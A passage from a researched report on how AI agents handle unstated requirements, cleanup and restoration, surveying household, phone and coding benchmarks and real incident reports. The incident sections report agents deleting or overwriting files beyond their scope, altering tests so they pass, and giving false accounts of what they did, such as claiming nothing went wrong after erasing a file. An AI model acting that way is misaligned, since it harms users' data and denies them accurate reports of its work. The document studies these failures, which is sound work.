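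Stating the conditions makes the test fair. Ten people who hadn't helped design the tasks completed 95.4% of them with the same controls as the models, and Wei and colleagues traced none of the participants' failures to an unclear request. But the scores measure whether agents do what the request says, and for many tasks they don't cover cleanup.

By that measure, the agents are still far behind people. The best of the ten models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 42.1% of the tasks. In 30% of its failures, it stopped before it had met the listed conditions, compared with 44% to 55% for the other models. In up to 11.7% of all tasks, GPT-6 Astra met every condition at some point but kept going and failed. These figures cover stated conditions in general, not cleanup specifically.

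Other household benchmarks have the same limitation. BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 simulated activities, defines success by conditions written for each activity. An agent therefore has to close a door only if the person who wrote that activity thought to require it.

### Asked to put things right

In the sample request for Wei and colleagues' task "inspect and restore a storage container", the agent must look inside a cabinet, close it if it contains dishes, and otherwise leave it open. Despite its name, the task doesn't directly test restoration, because the right final state depends on what is inside the cabinet, not on how the agent found the door. The table compares this rule with leaving the door as the agent found it.

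| Cabinet at the start | Final state the request requires | What restoring the door would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with dishes | Closed | Closed |
| Closed, without dishes | Open | Closed |
| Open, with dishes | Closed | Open |
| Open, without dishes | Open | Open |

An agent that always left the door as it found it would be right in two of the four cases. The task is a good test of whether an agent looks before it acts, since it must get a clear view of the inside to pass. But the request states the rule for the door, so an agent could pass every time and still leave the fridge open after fetching a beer.

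The results for simpler tasks suggest that opening and closing things is rarely the difficulty. In some tasks, the agent only has to open or close a cabinet, but the door is designed to move only part of the way at first, so the agent has to notice this and finish the job. These were among the easiest tasks for most models, and GPT-6 Astra completed every task with a partly opened door in one of the two simulators. Tasks that combined several steps were much harder. In the other simulator, the same model completed only 3.3% of the tasks that involved cooling something in the fridge, moving it elsewhere and leaving the fridge closed, though that score doesn't show which step went wrong.

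Room rearrangement tasks are similarly limited as evidence about cleanup, because the agent is told to return the room to an earlier arrangement. They can show whether an agent remembers where things were and can put them back, but not whether it would do so unasked after a task such as making toast.

### Conditions the request leaves out

FullHome, the household benchmark in *TaskGround*, hides the conditions for success. In one of its 400 tasks, rain is blowing into a grandmother's office while she waits for a call from her grandson. She asks a robot to get her cup and the small table ready in there. To succeed, the robot must close the window, clean the table and the cup, and put the cup on the table.

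The models read a complete description of the home in text, so they couldn't fail by misreading an image. In one simulator, when GPT-5 had to write out its actions directly, it completed 45.5% of the tasks that depended only on the final state and 26.0% of those that also required a particular order. In the final-state tasks, it met 77.9% of the individual hidden conditions. Many tasks can still fail at that rate, because an agent with an independent 78% chance of meeting each of three conditions would meet all three only 47% of the time.

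GPT-5's success rate on the final-state tasks rose to 73.5% with the researchers' system. The system had GPT-5 pick out the relevant objects and list the goals, then added some standard household steps and turned the result into actions. Many of the model's failures without the system therefore didn't come from a fixed limit on what it could infer. But the gain doesn't measure inference alone, because part of it came from the added steps and from leaving the details of each action to a program.

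These figures cover unstated requirements in general. The grandmother's window was already open when the robot arrived, and the robot hadn't dirtied the cup. If the robot opened a cupboard on the way and didn't close it, that would count against the robot only if the hidden list included the cupboard.

### Turning off what was turned on

Zhan and colleagues tested separately whether models understand temporal rules, such as turning off any oven that is on, and whether they follow them. To test understanding, they asked models to translate the rules from English into logic. GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3% of the rules about order, which include turning appliances off, and three other large models each translated at least 94.9% correctly.

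Zhan and colleagues found that models could translate rules about order correctly and still write plans that broke those rules. The table shows how often each model's plans and simulated runs counted as safe, with and without the rules in the prompt.

| Model | Safe plans, no rules given | Safe plans, rules in English | Safe runs, no rules given | Safe runs, rules in logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
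| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 71.8% | 40.3% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 90.6% | 26.2% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.5% | 84.3% | 29.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.4% | 94.2% | 28.4% | 34.9% |

The columns without rules are the most relevant to unstated conditions, because there the model had to supply the rules itself. Most plans were safe even then, and stating the rules added 4 to 11 percentage points. In the simulated runs, the rules helped GPT-5 considerably. They helped the other three models much less, and the share of those models' runs that were both safe and successful fell, from 19.6% to 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models did better when they had the rules, with GPT-5.5 reaching 51.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 41.2%.

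The plans and the runs used different simulators and tasks, so the gap between them doesn't only reflect how well agents carry out a plan. The scores also cover many rules besides switching things off, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. Some failures had nothing to do with finishing. In one run, the agent opened an overhead cabinet while holding a wine bottle, and the two collided.

One of the printed tasks, "Cook some food", also has a goal that conflicts with its safety rules. The goal requires the oven to be on at the end, with a saucepan on top of it, but a safety rule requires any oven that is on to be off eventually. No plan can satisfy both if they are read literally. The goal describes a meal that is still cooking. A person who asked for food would expect the oven to be off once the food was ready, but an agent can't be blamed for leaving it on when the task's goal requires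 that.

A rule that switches things off can also go too far. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts at tasks that involved carrying a lit candle was both safe and successful, partly because the robot passed close to towels and other flammable things. Zhan and colleagues then added a program that put the candle out whenever it detected something flammable nearby. This helped when the danger was in plain view, but they point out that somebody may want the candle for light. In that case, putting it out would be over-reach, and it would be better to move the towels or find a safer place for the candle.

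IS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for household agents, covers risks that arise during a task and that the agent must handle at the right step. The agent must handle some before a step, such as by removing metal from a microwave before starting it, and others afterwards, such as by turning off the stove once the food is cooked. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary of the main result, leading agents often miss these safety steps, even when they reason explicitly about safety. Only the risks that remain after the last step bear on whether the agent has finished the task properly.

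### What physical robots add

The evidence from physical robots is much weaker. Zhan and colleagues tested a robot arm fixed to a table, with a microwave that already had an aluminium can inside. The task was to heat some corn. In one plan the robot took the can out first, and in the other it left the can inside. The researchers carried out both plans, which showed that a rule checked in simulation can correspond to a real hazard. But the robot hadn't put the can there, and the instruction said not to leave any metal inside. It was also a single demonstration, so it can't provide a success rate to compare with those from hundreds of simulated tasks.

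Wei and colleagues instead took 2,387 moments from recordings of 200 real robot demonstrations and asked models to choose the next step. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, matched the demonstration 48.0% of the time. At the 407 moments when something had accidentally gone wrong and needed repair, it matched 35.6% of the time. Those repairs are the closest examples in the recordings to putting something right, but they were needed to continue the task and weren't cleanup after it.

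A recording also can't show what state the model would have left the room in. If the model chooses to walk away from an open fridge, the recording still continues with what the robot originally did, and the next question starts from there. To find out whether a robot leaves a home in order, an evaluator has to let it finish a job and then check the room.

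## Do software agents meet requirements they were not given?

Nearly everyone wants a tap turned off after use, but the right final state of a phone or software project often depends on details the agent has to look up. For example, whether to turn the volume back down depends on how loud it was before and why the agent changed it. In 2026 researchers tested software agents on many kinds of unstated requirement. Most of the results concern requirements such as protecting privacy or charging a customer only once, so they don't show whether agents clean up. Two sets of results directly concern cleanup and restoration, one on phone settings that an agent should have changed only temporarily and the other on what agents leave behind when their own code fails halfway.

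### Hidden requirements on a phone

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave 16 models 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Each request sounds simple, but the right response depends on something the agent can find only by looking, such as a calendar entry or a setting. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone from a written description of the apps and what each action does. The agent can take up to 50 steps and decides when it has finished. Another model checks the run against a list of criteria, usually three to five, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

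The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of the tasks, though on average it met 72.7% of a task's criteria. On a later leaderboard, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter list Claude Opus 4.6 first with 53.2%. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower, at 45.9% and 43.9%, although the margin of error is almost 7 points either way. DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4% in the original paper and 34.6% on the leaderboard, which suggests that the version or the set-up changed. All these models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

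The scores also don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter deliberately chose difficult tasks. One model wrote a task and another attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model made the task harder, for instance by adding a condition about timing, and the cycle repeated. After people had checked the tasks for fairness, the researchers kept only those on which at least one leading model failed, scoring 70% or less, and at least one met every criterion.

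This rule can make a model's score much lower than its success rate on ordinary requests. Suppose the leading models all handle 900 of 1,000 ordinary requests, all fail 20, and disagree on the other 80. Only those 80 would stay in the test, so a model that passed half of them would score 50%, although it had handled 940 of the original 1,000.

In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four of the six recordings are older than the user's 90-day limit, but two of those are attached to unfinished reminders. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 went by the date and deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2% of the tasks overall, checked the reminders and deleted only the two that nobody needed. An agent cleaning up after its own work could make the same mistake if it picked out its leftovers by date or file name, though this task doesn't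 test that kind of cleanup because the user asked for the deletion.

### Sharing a pair of earphones

In another task, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can wear one each and listen to a podcast. The request doesn't mention sound settings, but in stereo each person would hear only one channel. The phone's balance is also set to 0.85, where 0 is fully left and 1 is fully right, so whoever wore the left AirPod would hear much quieter sound.

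GPT-5 met all four conditions in eight steps:

| Condition for passing | Why it matters | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague's AirPods are connected | The user asked for this | Paired them, then connected them |
| Mono audio is on | Each earphone plays the full sound | Read the audio settings, then switched it on |
| The balance is between 0.45 and 0.55 | Both people hear about the same volume | Moved it from 0.85 to 0.5 |
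| The podcast is playing through those AirPods | Switching to mono pauses it on this phone | Pressed play |

Many agents did only part of this. Among the partly failed runs that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter analysed, the agent switched on mono audio in 89%, but also centred the balance in only 11%.

GPT-5 left something unfinished despite its perfect score. When the colleague takes the AirPods back, the phone will still be in mono with the balance in the middle, and on this simulated phone both settings will also apply to the user's own AirPods. The user may have originally set the balance to 0.85 because they hear less well in their right ear. None of the four conditions requires the agent to restore the old balance or mention it, although GPT-5 had read the old value and could have put it back.

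The agent can't restore the settings straight away, because two people are still listening. The right moment comes after the agent has finished the job, when it may no longer be running. It could tell the user what it changed and what the old values were, or arrange for the phone to restore them later.

### Changes meant to be temporary

In an appendix about why agents failed, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report that, across seven models, agents didn't restore things afterwards in 58% of the scenarios that involved temporary changes. In one task, a user asks for fewer distractions while reading, and the phone is playing ocean sounds in the background. Agents turned the sounds off but didn't turn them back on when the user had finished reading.

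In another task, a user wants less on-screen motion during a video-editing session, which the calendar shows ending in two hours. Agents changed the setting for the whole phone without scheduling a change back. Across ten models, agents had no plan to reverse the change in 64% of requests that implied a time limit.

These two figures are the study's most direct evidence about restoration. They come from an analysis of 156 runs that the researchers selected because the agent had met some criteria and missed others, so they aren't general failure rates. They show that forgetting to restore a setting was a common fault among these partial failures and wasn't limited to one model.

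Whether the agent should restore a setting afterward can depend on a few words in the request. A user who says "turn off background sounds" presumably wants them to stay off, but if the user adds "while I read", the agent should probably turn them back on afterward. Even then, if the ocean sounds help the user concentrate, the agent should have left them on.

An agent can also avoid the problem by choosing a tool that changes less. When a user needed to read small print on a PDF map, some agents increased the phone's system-wide text size, which had no effect on the map. The phone's magnifier would have worked without leaving a setting to change back. Four models made this kind of mistake in 43% of the scenarios where a narrower tool was available.

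### The payment that had already gone through

A principal can also leave out a requirement because they have misunderstood the problem. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". But the request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost.

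Suppose 100 payments time out in a day, but the shop has already charged 90 of those customers. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge all 90 again. If the agent reads the logs first, it can make the program check whether each payment went through and retry only the ten that didn't.

The owner never said to charge each customer only once, but would have answered "of course" if an officious bystander had asked. The case still differs from the open fridge, because someone who asks for a beer knows how fridges work and just doesn't mention the door, whereas the shop's owner has asked for something that conflicts with what they want. The agent can't learn this from general knowledge of what people like, so it has to look at the shop's records.

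### Telling the agent everything, or only part

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called TiGanEval around cases like this. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as designing an experiment. Each task has five requirements, all of which the agent can discover from the project's code or records, or by running experiments. The user's first message covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

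The researchers compared three conditions:

- **Literal:** the agent gets the incomplete message, with instructions to treat it as the complete specification and infer nothing more.
- **Partial:** the agent gets the same message, with instructions to treat it as evidence and investigate the project.
- **Full:** the agent gets the same instructions as in the partial condition, but the message states all five requirements.

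In the shop example, an agent in the literal condition would add the retry, one in the partial condition should look for evidence that the retry is safe, and one in the full condition would read that each order must be charged exactly once. In the literal and partial conditions, the agent can submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, a simulated user describes one problem they noticed, such as an order charged twice, and asks for a correction.

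The table shows how often the eight leading models in the test met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four submissions | Full, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
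| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

On the first submission, every model's score fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the message was incomplete. The same models usually succeeded with a full specification, so most of the loss came from not working out the unstated requirements. All-or-nothing scoring makes the drop look steeper, since the share of individual requirements met fell by a smaller 23 to 43 points. The drop also depends on how much the researchers left out of the message, so it doesn't measure how much agents lose on ordinary requests.

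Telling the models to treat the message as evidence raised the share of requirements they met on their first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points, compared with following the message literally.

TiGanEval measures missing requirements in general. The requirements Liu and colleagues print concern how the delivered program behaves, and two of them resemble cleanup. In one task, a program must close each connection when it finishes, fails or stops early. In another, deleting a saved configuration must also delete the records that belong to it, and nothing else. GPT-5.6-Luna met the second requirement only after the user complained about leftover records. But an agent could meet both requirements and still leave its own debugging script in the project.

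### Evidence the agents had and didn't use

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition and gave each one a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent made up its own rule in place of one the project documents | 25 |
| A check the agent ran showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the case the user reported but not the rule behind it | 11 |
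| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the question | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent got stuck, for instance by repeating the same action | 24 |

In the first five groups, which make up 72 of the runs, the agent mishandled evidence it had available. Many of the runs in which the agent got stuck used small models.

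Agents found requirements more easily when breaking them caused a visible fault. In the software tasks, the leading models' first submissions in the partial condition earned 56% to 81% of their full-specification score, compared with 30% to 66% in the research tasks. A program that breaks a requirement often shows the fault when the agent runs it, but an experiment with badly chosen limits runs without error. TiGanEval didn't test for forgotten files and servers, but they are probably more like the badly chosen limits, because the date test passes whether or not the agent has stopped its server.

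After a user complained, the leading models fixed only 37% to 59% of the reported problems by their next submission. They met at most 18% of the remaining unmet requirements before the user mentioned them. Part of the difficulty is that users describe symptoms. An agent told that one program hadn't released its connection might repair that case and miss others where the same thing could happen.

More planning didn't help. Liu and colleagues gave three models a separate planning phase, in which they could read files and run experiments but not edit anything. The success rate stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Those falls amount to three and two of the 64 tasks, so they are weak evidence that planning does harm. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

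### What real users leave out at first

TiGanEval's users are simulated, but Liu and colleagues also studied 100 real sessions between people and coding agents from the SWE-chat collection. Users sent an average of about 17 messages per session. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out a requirement that later proved necessary. Reviewers judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

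The agent may not have been able to infer these requirements at the start, because the reviewers counted evidence that appeared during the session, such as error messages and the results of earlier work. The reviewers also knew what the user asked for later, which may have made some requirements look more obvious than they were. The figures cover everything from the scope of the task to how the agent should deliver the result, with no separate figure for cleanup.

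The other 48% matter as much to someone designing an agent. If reviewers who had read the whole session couldn't see how to infer a requirement, a more careful agent probably couldn't either, and would have to ask or wait for the user to mention it.

### Assistants that know their user

An assistant that works with the same person for weeks has more information about what that person wants. In *π-BENCH* (2026), nine models worked for five simulated people, including a researcher, a law trainee and a pharmacist. Each person had 20 tasks, and the agent kept its files and could use what it had learned in earlier sessions. The tasks contain 524 unstated needs.

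An agent gets credit for a need if it meets the need unprompted or asks a question that specifically targets it. Otherwise, the simulated user eventually states the need. The agent's proactivity score is the share of needs it gets credit for, and a separate completeness score measures how much of the work it got right in the end.

In one example, a student asked for a week of meals costing 20 to 30 yuan each. In an earlier session, the student had mentioned their weight and their plan to gain muscle. Claude Opus 4.6 took this goal into account from its first reply and chose high-protein meals. DeepSeek V3.2 started with a general budget plan, and the student had to repeat the details. Neither model offered a substitute for each meal until the student asked, although the student had previously shown a preference for backup options.

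GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, 67.0%. Kimi K2.5 scored 43.1%, but its completeness score of 61.6% was close to GPT-5.4's 65.6%. Kimi could do much of the work, but it needed the user to explain more of it first. The agents seldom asked good questions. Depending on the model, they met 44% to 63% of the needs unprompted, identified another 8% to 12% by asking, and left the rest to the user. When the researchers removed the earlier sessions that a task depended on, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by only 2.5.

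These scores cover unstated needs in general. A few of the tasks involve cleanup, but in the one that *π-BENCH* prints in detail, the law trainee explicitly asks for it, telling the agent to create a temporary board of reminders and delete it before replying. (The request is odd, because it removes the reminders before anyone could need them.) GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 both deleted the board, though Kimi left the deadline for a reply out of its text message. This shows that both agents could clean up when told to, but not whether they would have done so unasked.

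The completeness score is also less suited to cleanup than to documents, because it can credit a result that the agent achieved at any point in the session. That is reasonable for a written report, but it could also credit a robot for closing the fridge even if the robot later reopened it.

### When the agent's own code fails halfway

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied a situation in which agents easily leave unwanted changes behind. Many agents work by writing short blocks of code that carry out several actions. A block might add a product to a shopping cart and save an address, then fail while placing the order. The first two changes remain, so if the agent corrects the block and runs it all again, it may end up with two of the product and two copies of the address.

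Trofimov and Novikov used recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps whose databases show what an agent changed. In 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 blocks that failed after at least one action that changed a database. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent issued the same actions again. Some actions can safely be repeated, so the researchers sampled 200 cases and compared the databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. Two language models judged whether the agent had done harm, and one of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and every case labelled harmful.

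In 143 cases, the databases confirmed that some actions had taken effect before the failure, and the reviewers could decide whether harm followed. The agent did harm in 30 of these, and in all 30 the damage was still there at the end. This is 21% of the sample, but the published estimate is 24.6% because older models produced most of the failures and the sample included relatively few of them. Each sampled case from an older model stands for about 14 cases in the full collection, and each from a newer model for about five:

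$$\frac{18 \times 14.03 + 12 \times 5.14}{61 \times 14.03 + 82 \times 5.14} \approx 0.246$$

Among cases from older models, 18 of 61 were harmful, compared with 12 of 82 from newer models. The 95% interval is wide, from 15.6% to 34.4%.

In 20 of the 30 harmful cases, the agent had left duplicates behind, such as an extra item in the cart. In six cases, the agent made a new mistake, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. An agent might have made that mistake without the earlier failure, and Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the failure caused all the harm.

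In the remaining four cases, the agent destroyed something the user already had. In three of these, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run, using an option that clears the cart before adding a product. It may have used this option to remove items it had added earlier.

This is the most direct evidence here about leftovers, but it is narrow. The 24.6% applies only when a block failed partway and a database check confirmed that it had changed something, so it isn't the share of all tasks that end in damage. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping app. Only nine of the 200 sampled cases involve models from 2026, and gpt-oss-20b accounts for more than half of the 143, so current agents may do much better.

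Software engineers have a standard way to prevent duplicates, which would also help with the shop's payments. They give each operation an identifier, and if the same identifier arrives twice, the system returns the earlier result instead of acting again. In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov asked gpt-oss-20b to supply the identifiers. With this system, the number of its recoveries that did harm fell only from six to five, partly because the model gave repeated operations new identifiers.

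The system could instead recognise a repeat by comparing what each action does. On the recorded runs, this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases, depending on how strict the comparison was. But in 30 cases, most of them harmless, it would also have flagged actions that the task needed. For example, an agent that has cleared the cart after a rejected order may need to add the same product again. The comparison also wouldn't have fully prevented the harm in any of the six cases where the agent did something wrong for the first time, because an order for the wrong product doesn't repeat anything.

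## What do agents leave behind, or wrongly remove, in real work?

These tests used simulated shopping carts and phone settings, so nobody lost anything that mattered. People also use agents on their own computers, where few compare their files before and after a task. Much of the evidence about real use therefore comes from users who noticed a problem and complained in public.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of such complaints. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking permission.) It covers 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, which are public notes to a program's developers about a fault. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. The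 reports concern 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37).

The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. In 158 of the reports, an agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack a user through an agent, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm.

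The table covers the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Each row leaves out reports that didn't give the answer.

| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote over or altered files 44%; deleted files 39%; leaked secrets such as passwords 17% |
| How did it react? | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68%; apologised 21%; gave a false account 11% |
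| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%; later 10%; never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%; with a lot of effort 29%; only partly 17%; not at all 23% |

These figures cover deletion for any reason, so the 39% includes reports in which the agent wasn't tidying up. They also aren't failure rates, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. Claude Code may top the list mainly because many people use it.

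Someone whose agent wipes a drive is also much more likely to report it than someone who finds a stray test file, and none of the study's categories covers leftover files. Users can't report a loss they never discover, so the true share who notice immediately is probably lower than 83%. Security researchers, not the affected users, reported the cases in the "never" group. The study is good evidence that agents sometimes destroy things people want, but it can't show whether they more often remove too much or too little.

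### When clearing up destroys something

Several of the reports describe an agent deleting, moving or putting away files. The details come from the published paper and an earlier version by Zhong and colleagues.

| What the agent was doing | What went wrong | What the user lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting only the files it had created, as the user asked | It went on to delete files it hadn't created | All the project's code |
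| Archiving files, as the user asked | It deleted unfamiliar files instead of archiving them | The files that belonged in the archive |
| Deleting a file named "~" | The computer read "~" as shorthand for the user's home folder | The home folder |
| Copying documents stored in iCloud and removing the originals | The copies were empty placeholders | 110 legal documents |
| Installing an add-on | It corrupted a settings file and then deleted it | All the server settings and access tokens in that file |

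The user in the first case gave almost the same instruction that the coding agent in *KISS Sorcar* received, but it wasn't enough. Zhong and colleagues class the failure as one of scope, meaning the agent understood what kind of action the user wanted but applied it too widely. They count 50 such reports, including one in which a user asked for a file in the project and the agent searched the whole home folder.

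The agent that deleted files it should have archived had the wrong goal. Archiving and deleting both leave a folder looking tidy, but only archiving keeps the files. Zhong and colleagues put 76 reports in this group. Many don't involve tidying, such as reports of agents that changed a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program.

The agent that deleted the home folder had probably judged the situation correctly, since a file named "~" is usually there by accident, but it didn't tell the computer to treat the symbol as a name. In another report, a misplaced quotation mark made a command wipe an entire drive. Better judgement about what users want wouldn't have prevented either loss. The study attributes 27 reports to incorrect use of a tool, though a report can belong to more than one group.

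Few of these cases are clear examples of over-reach. In the first two, the user had asked the agent to delete or archive the files, and the agent did it badly. The settings file may be closer to over-reach, because the agent had damaged it and may have regarded it as rubbish, but the short description doesn't give the agent's reason.

Agents can also restore a project to the wrong state. In one report, a command in Git, a version-control system, destroyed a day's work that the user hadn't committed. Git has commands that return a project to its last commit and delete files Git isn't tracking. An agent might use them to remove a debugging script and undo its own temporary changes. But the last commit is the wrong state to restore if the user has edited anything since. If the coding agent in the date example used these commands, it would delete its script and also any new file the user was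 working on, and Git couldn't recover that file.

Some agents then gave the user false information, which made the loss harder to repair. One reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Another deleted its own specification and denied knowing anything about it, and a third made up a story about restoring files that had never been committed. A user who believes such a report may keep working and overwrite data that a recovery program could have saved.

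The model's mistakes played a part in 168 of the 290 reports and harness failures in 218, with many reports in both groups. For example, a harness can block its built-in delete function but still let the agent run a command that deletes the same file. Zhong and colleagues therefore propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

### Test files left in the project

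Complaints about what agents leave behind are usually milder. One programmer noticed that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, often wrote a test program or two to investigate a problem, sometimes with a folder of test data. The programmer approved of this and often worked the same way, but on a handful of occasions the agent left all of these files behind.

When the programmer asked the agent to clean up its test files, it did so without trouble, so it could still tell which files were its own but hadn't treated deleting them as part of the job. The programmer hadn't noticed a previous agent leaving files behind, but couldn't tell whether the model or the harness was responsible. This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

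An agent's small experimental files take up almost no disk space, but if the user commits everything in the folder without looking, they become part of the project's shared history. Other developers then have to work out whether the files matter.

### Mess that the harness makes

Some of the largest messes come from the harness rather than from any decision by the model. A Claude Code user found 107 GB of temporary files on their computer after a few days of running many sessions at once. The harness had saved the output of background tasks and never deleted it, even when a session ended. The disk became so full that other programs failed.

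The model hadn't chosen to create these files. Even a model that judged its user's wishes perfectly would have left the same 107 GB unless somebody had told it about the files and let it delete them. The user's solution was to schedule a command that deletes any file older than an hour. This keeps the disk clear but could also delete output that a paused session still needs, because age alone doesn't show whether anyone has finished with a file.

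Other harnesses have had similar faults. A post on Cursor's user forum, *Devcontainer `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` grew to ~1.15 TB inside OrbStack/Docker writable layers*, describes a Mac whose 2 TB disk was nearly full, mainly because of files left by Cursor's sandbox, a closed-off area where it runs commands to limit damage. The sandbox had stored the by-products of building programs in one folder after another. The folders survived each restart because they were inside a container, a kind of simulated computer.

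In *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a user complains that the internal log of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps filling the disk. The user wrote a script that deletes the log and shuts down Codex so that the computer can free the space.

All three users had residue they didn't want. Which part of the system produced it matters little to them but does matter to developers, because training a model to tidy up won't fix a harness that never deletes its own logs.

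A harness can also give the agent false information about what is still running. A bug report on Google's forum for AI developers describes commands that had finished but stayed on the agent's list of running commands, some for more than six hours. The agent kept checking on a finished command until the user stepped in. Such errors would make forgotten servers harder to find, because an agent that checked the list before finishing couldn't tell which commands were still running.

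Zhong and colleagues' study doesn't help much with forgotten servers either, because it covers only files. Its counts would include a server that an agent left running, or a rented machine that kept adding charges, only if it also damaged or exposed somebody's files.

### Would a maintainer accept the work?

Maintainers decide which changes go into a software project. Their decisions are a useful check on whether work is finished, because a maintainer can reject a change that passes every automated test.

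An early comparison from August 2025 covered changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for two large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. Reviewers examined 15 of its changes by hand and found none ready to merge into the projects. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that fixing those would take a person an average of 26 minutes each. The usual problems were too few new tests, missing documentation and bad formatting. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and the model is now far out of date.

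A larger comparison followed in March 2026. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told which changes came from AI. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the same projects had accepted.

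That shortfall came from changes that, according to the maintainers, didn't solve the problem, broke something else or were badly written. Leftover debugging files didn't contribute to it. Nobody had instructed the agents to delete these files, so the researchers removed them before the review or told the maintainers to ignore them. At least some agents therefore left debugging files behind, but the results don't show how many, or how often a maintainer would have rejected a change for that reason.

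Newer models do better, but the standard has risen too. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the criteria for judging the results and marked some as blockers, which a change must meet before they would accept it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

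One type of criterion could detect some leftovers. The maintainer can specify which files the agent may change, which it mustn't touch and which it must delete, and can limit how many files or lines it changes. A maintainer can't predict what an agent will call its debugging script, so a list of files to delete wouldn't catch it, but a list of permitted files would. In the date example, such a check could also catch the altered time zone if the configuration file belongs to the project. It wouldn't catch the local server, because it looks only at the submitted changes. (The benchmark's own testing program does clean up: it adds test files to the project, runs them and removes them.)

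Many of the other criteria are unrelated to leftovers. In one task, the agent had to send every warning message in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would have seen the same text, but the maintainer had made this grounds for rejecting the work, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

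Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps most of this method and adds larger tasks and stricter criteria. Some of the new criteria measure what Cognition calls thoroughness, or meeting requirements that an agent could infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent will fix both.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch in October 2026 (45.5%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (42.8%) and Grok 4.7 (28.6%). Newer models may do better. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described Claude Fable 5.2 as setting a new bar in coding.

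A model that cleared every blocker in half of the tasks, and met 90% of the weighted criteria in those, would score 45%, so these scores aren't acceptance rates. The benchmark shows that the best agents still miss a large part of what maintainers want. But each score combines correctness, design, testing, style and scope in a single number, so it's unknown how much of the shortfall comes from poor cleanup, such as stray files.

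### What users correct

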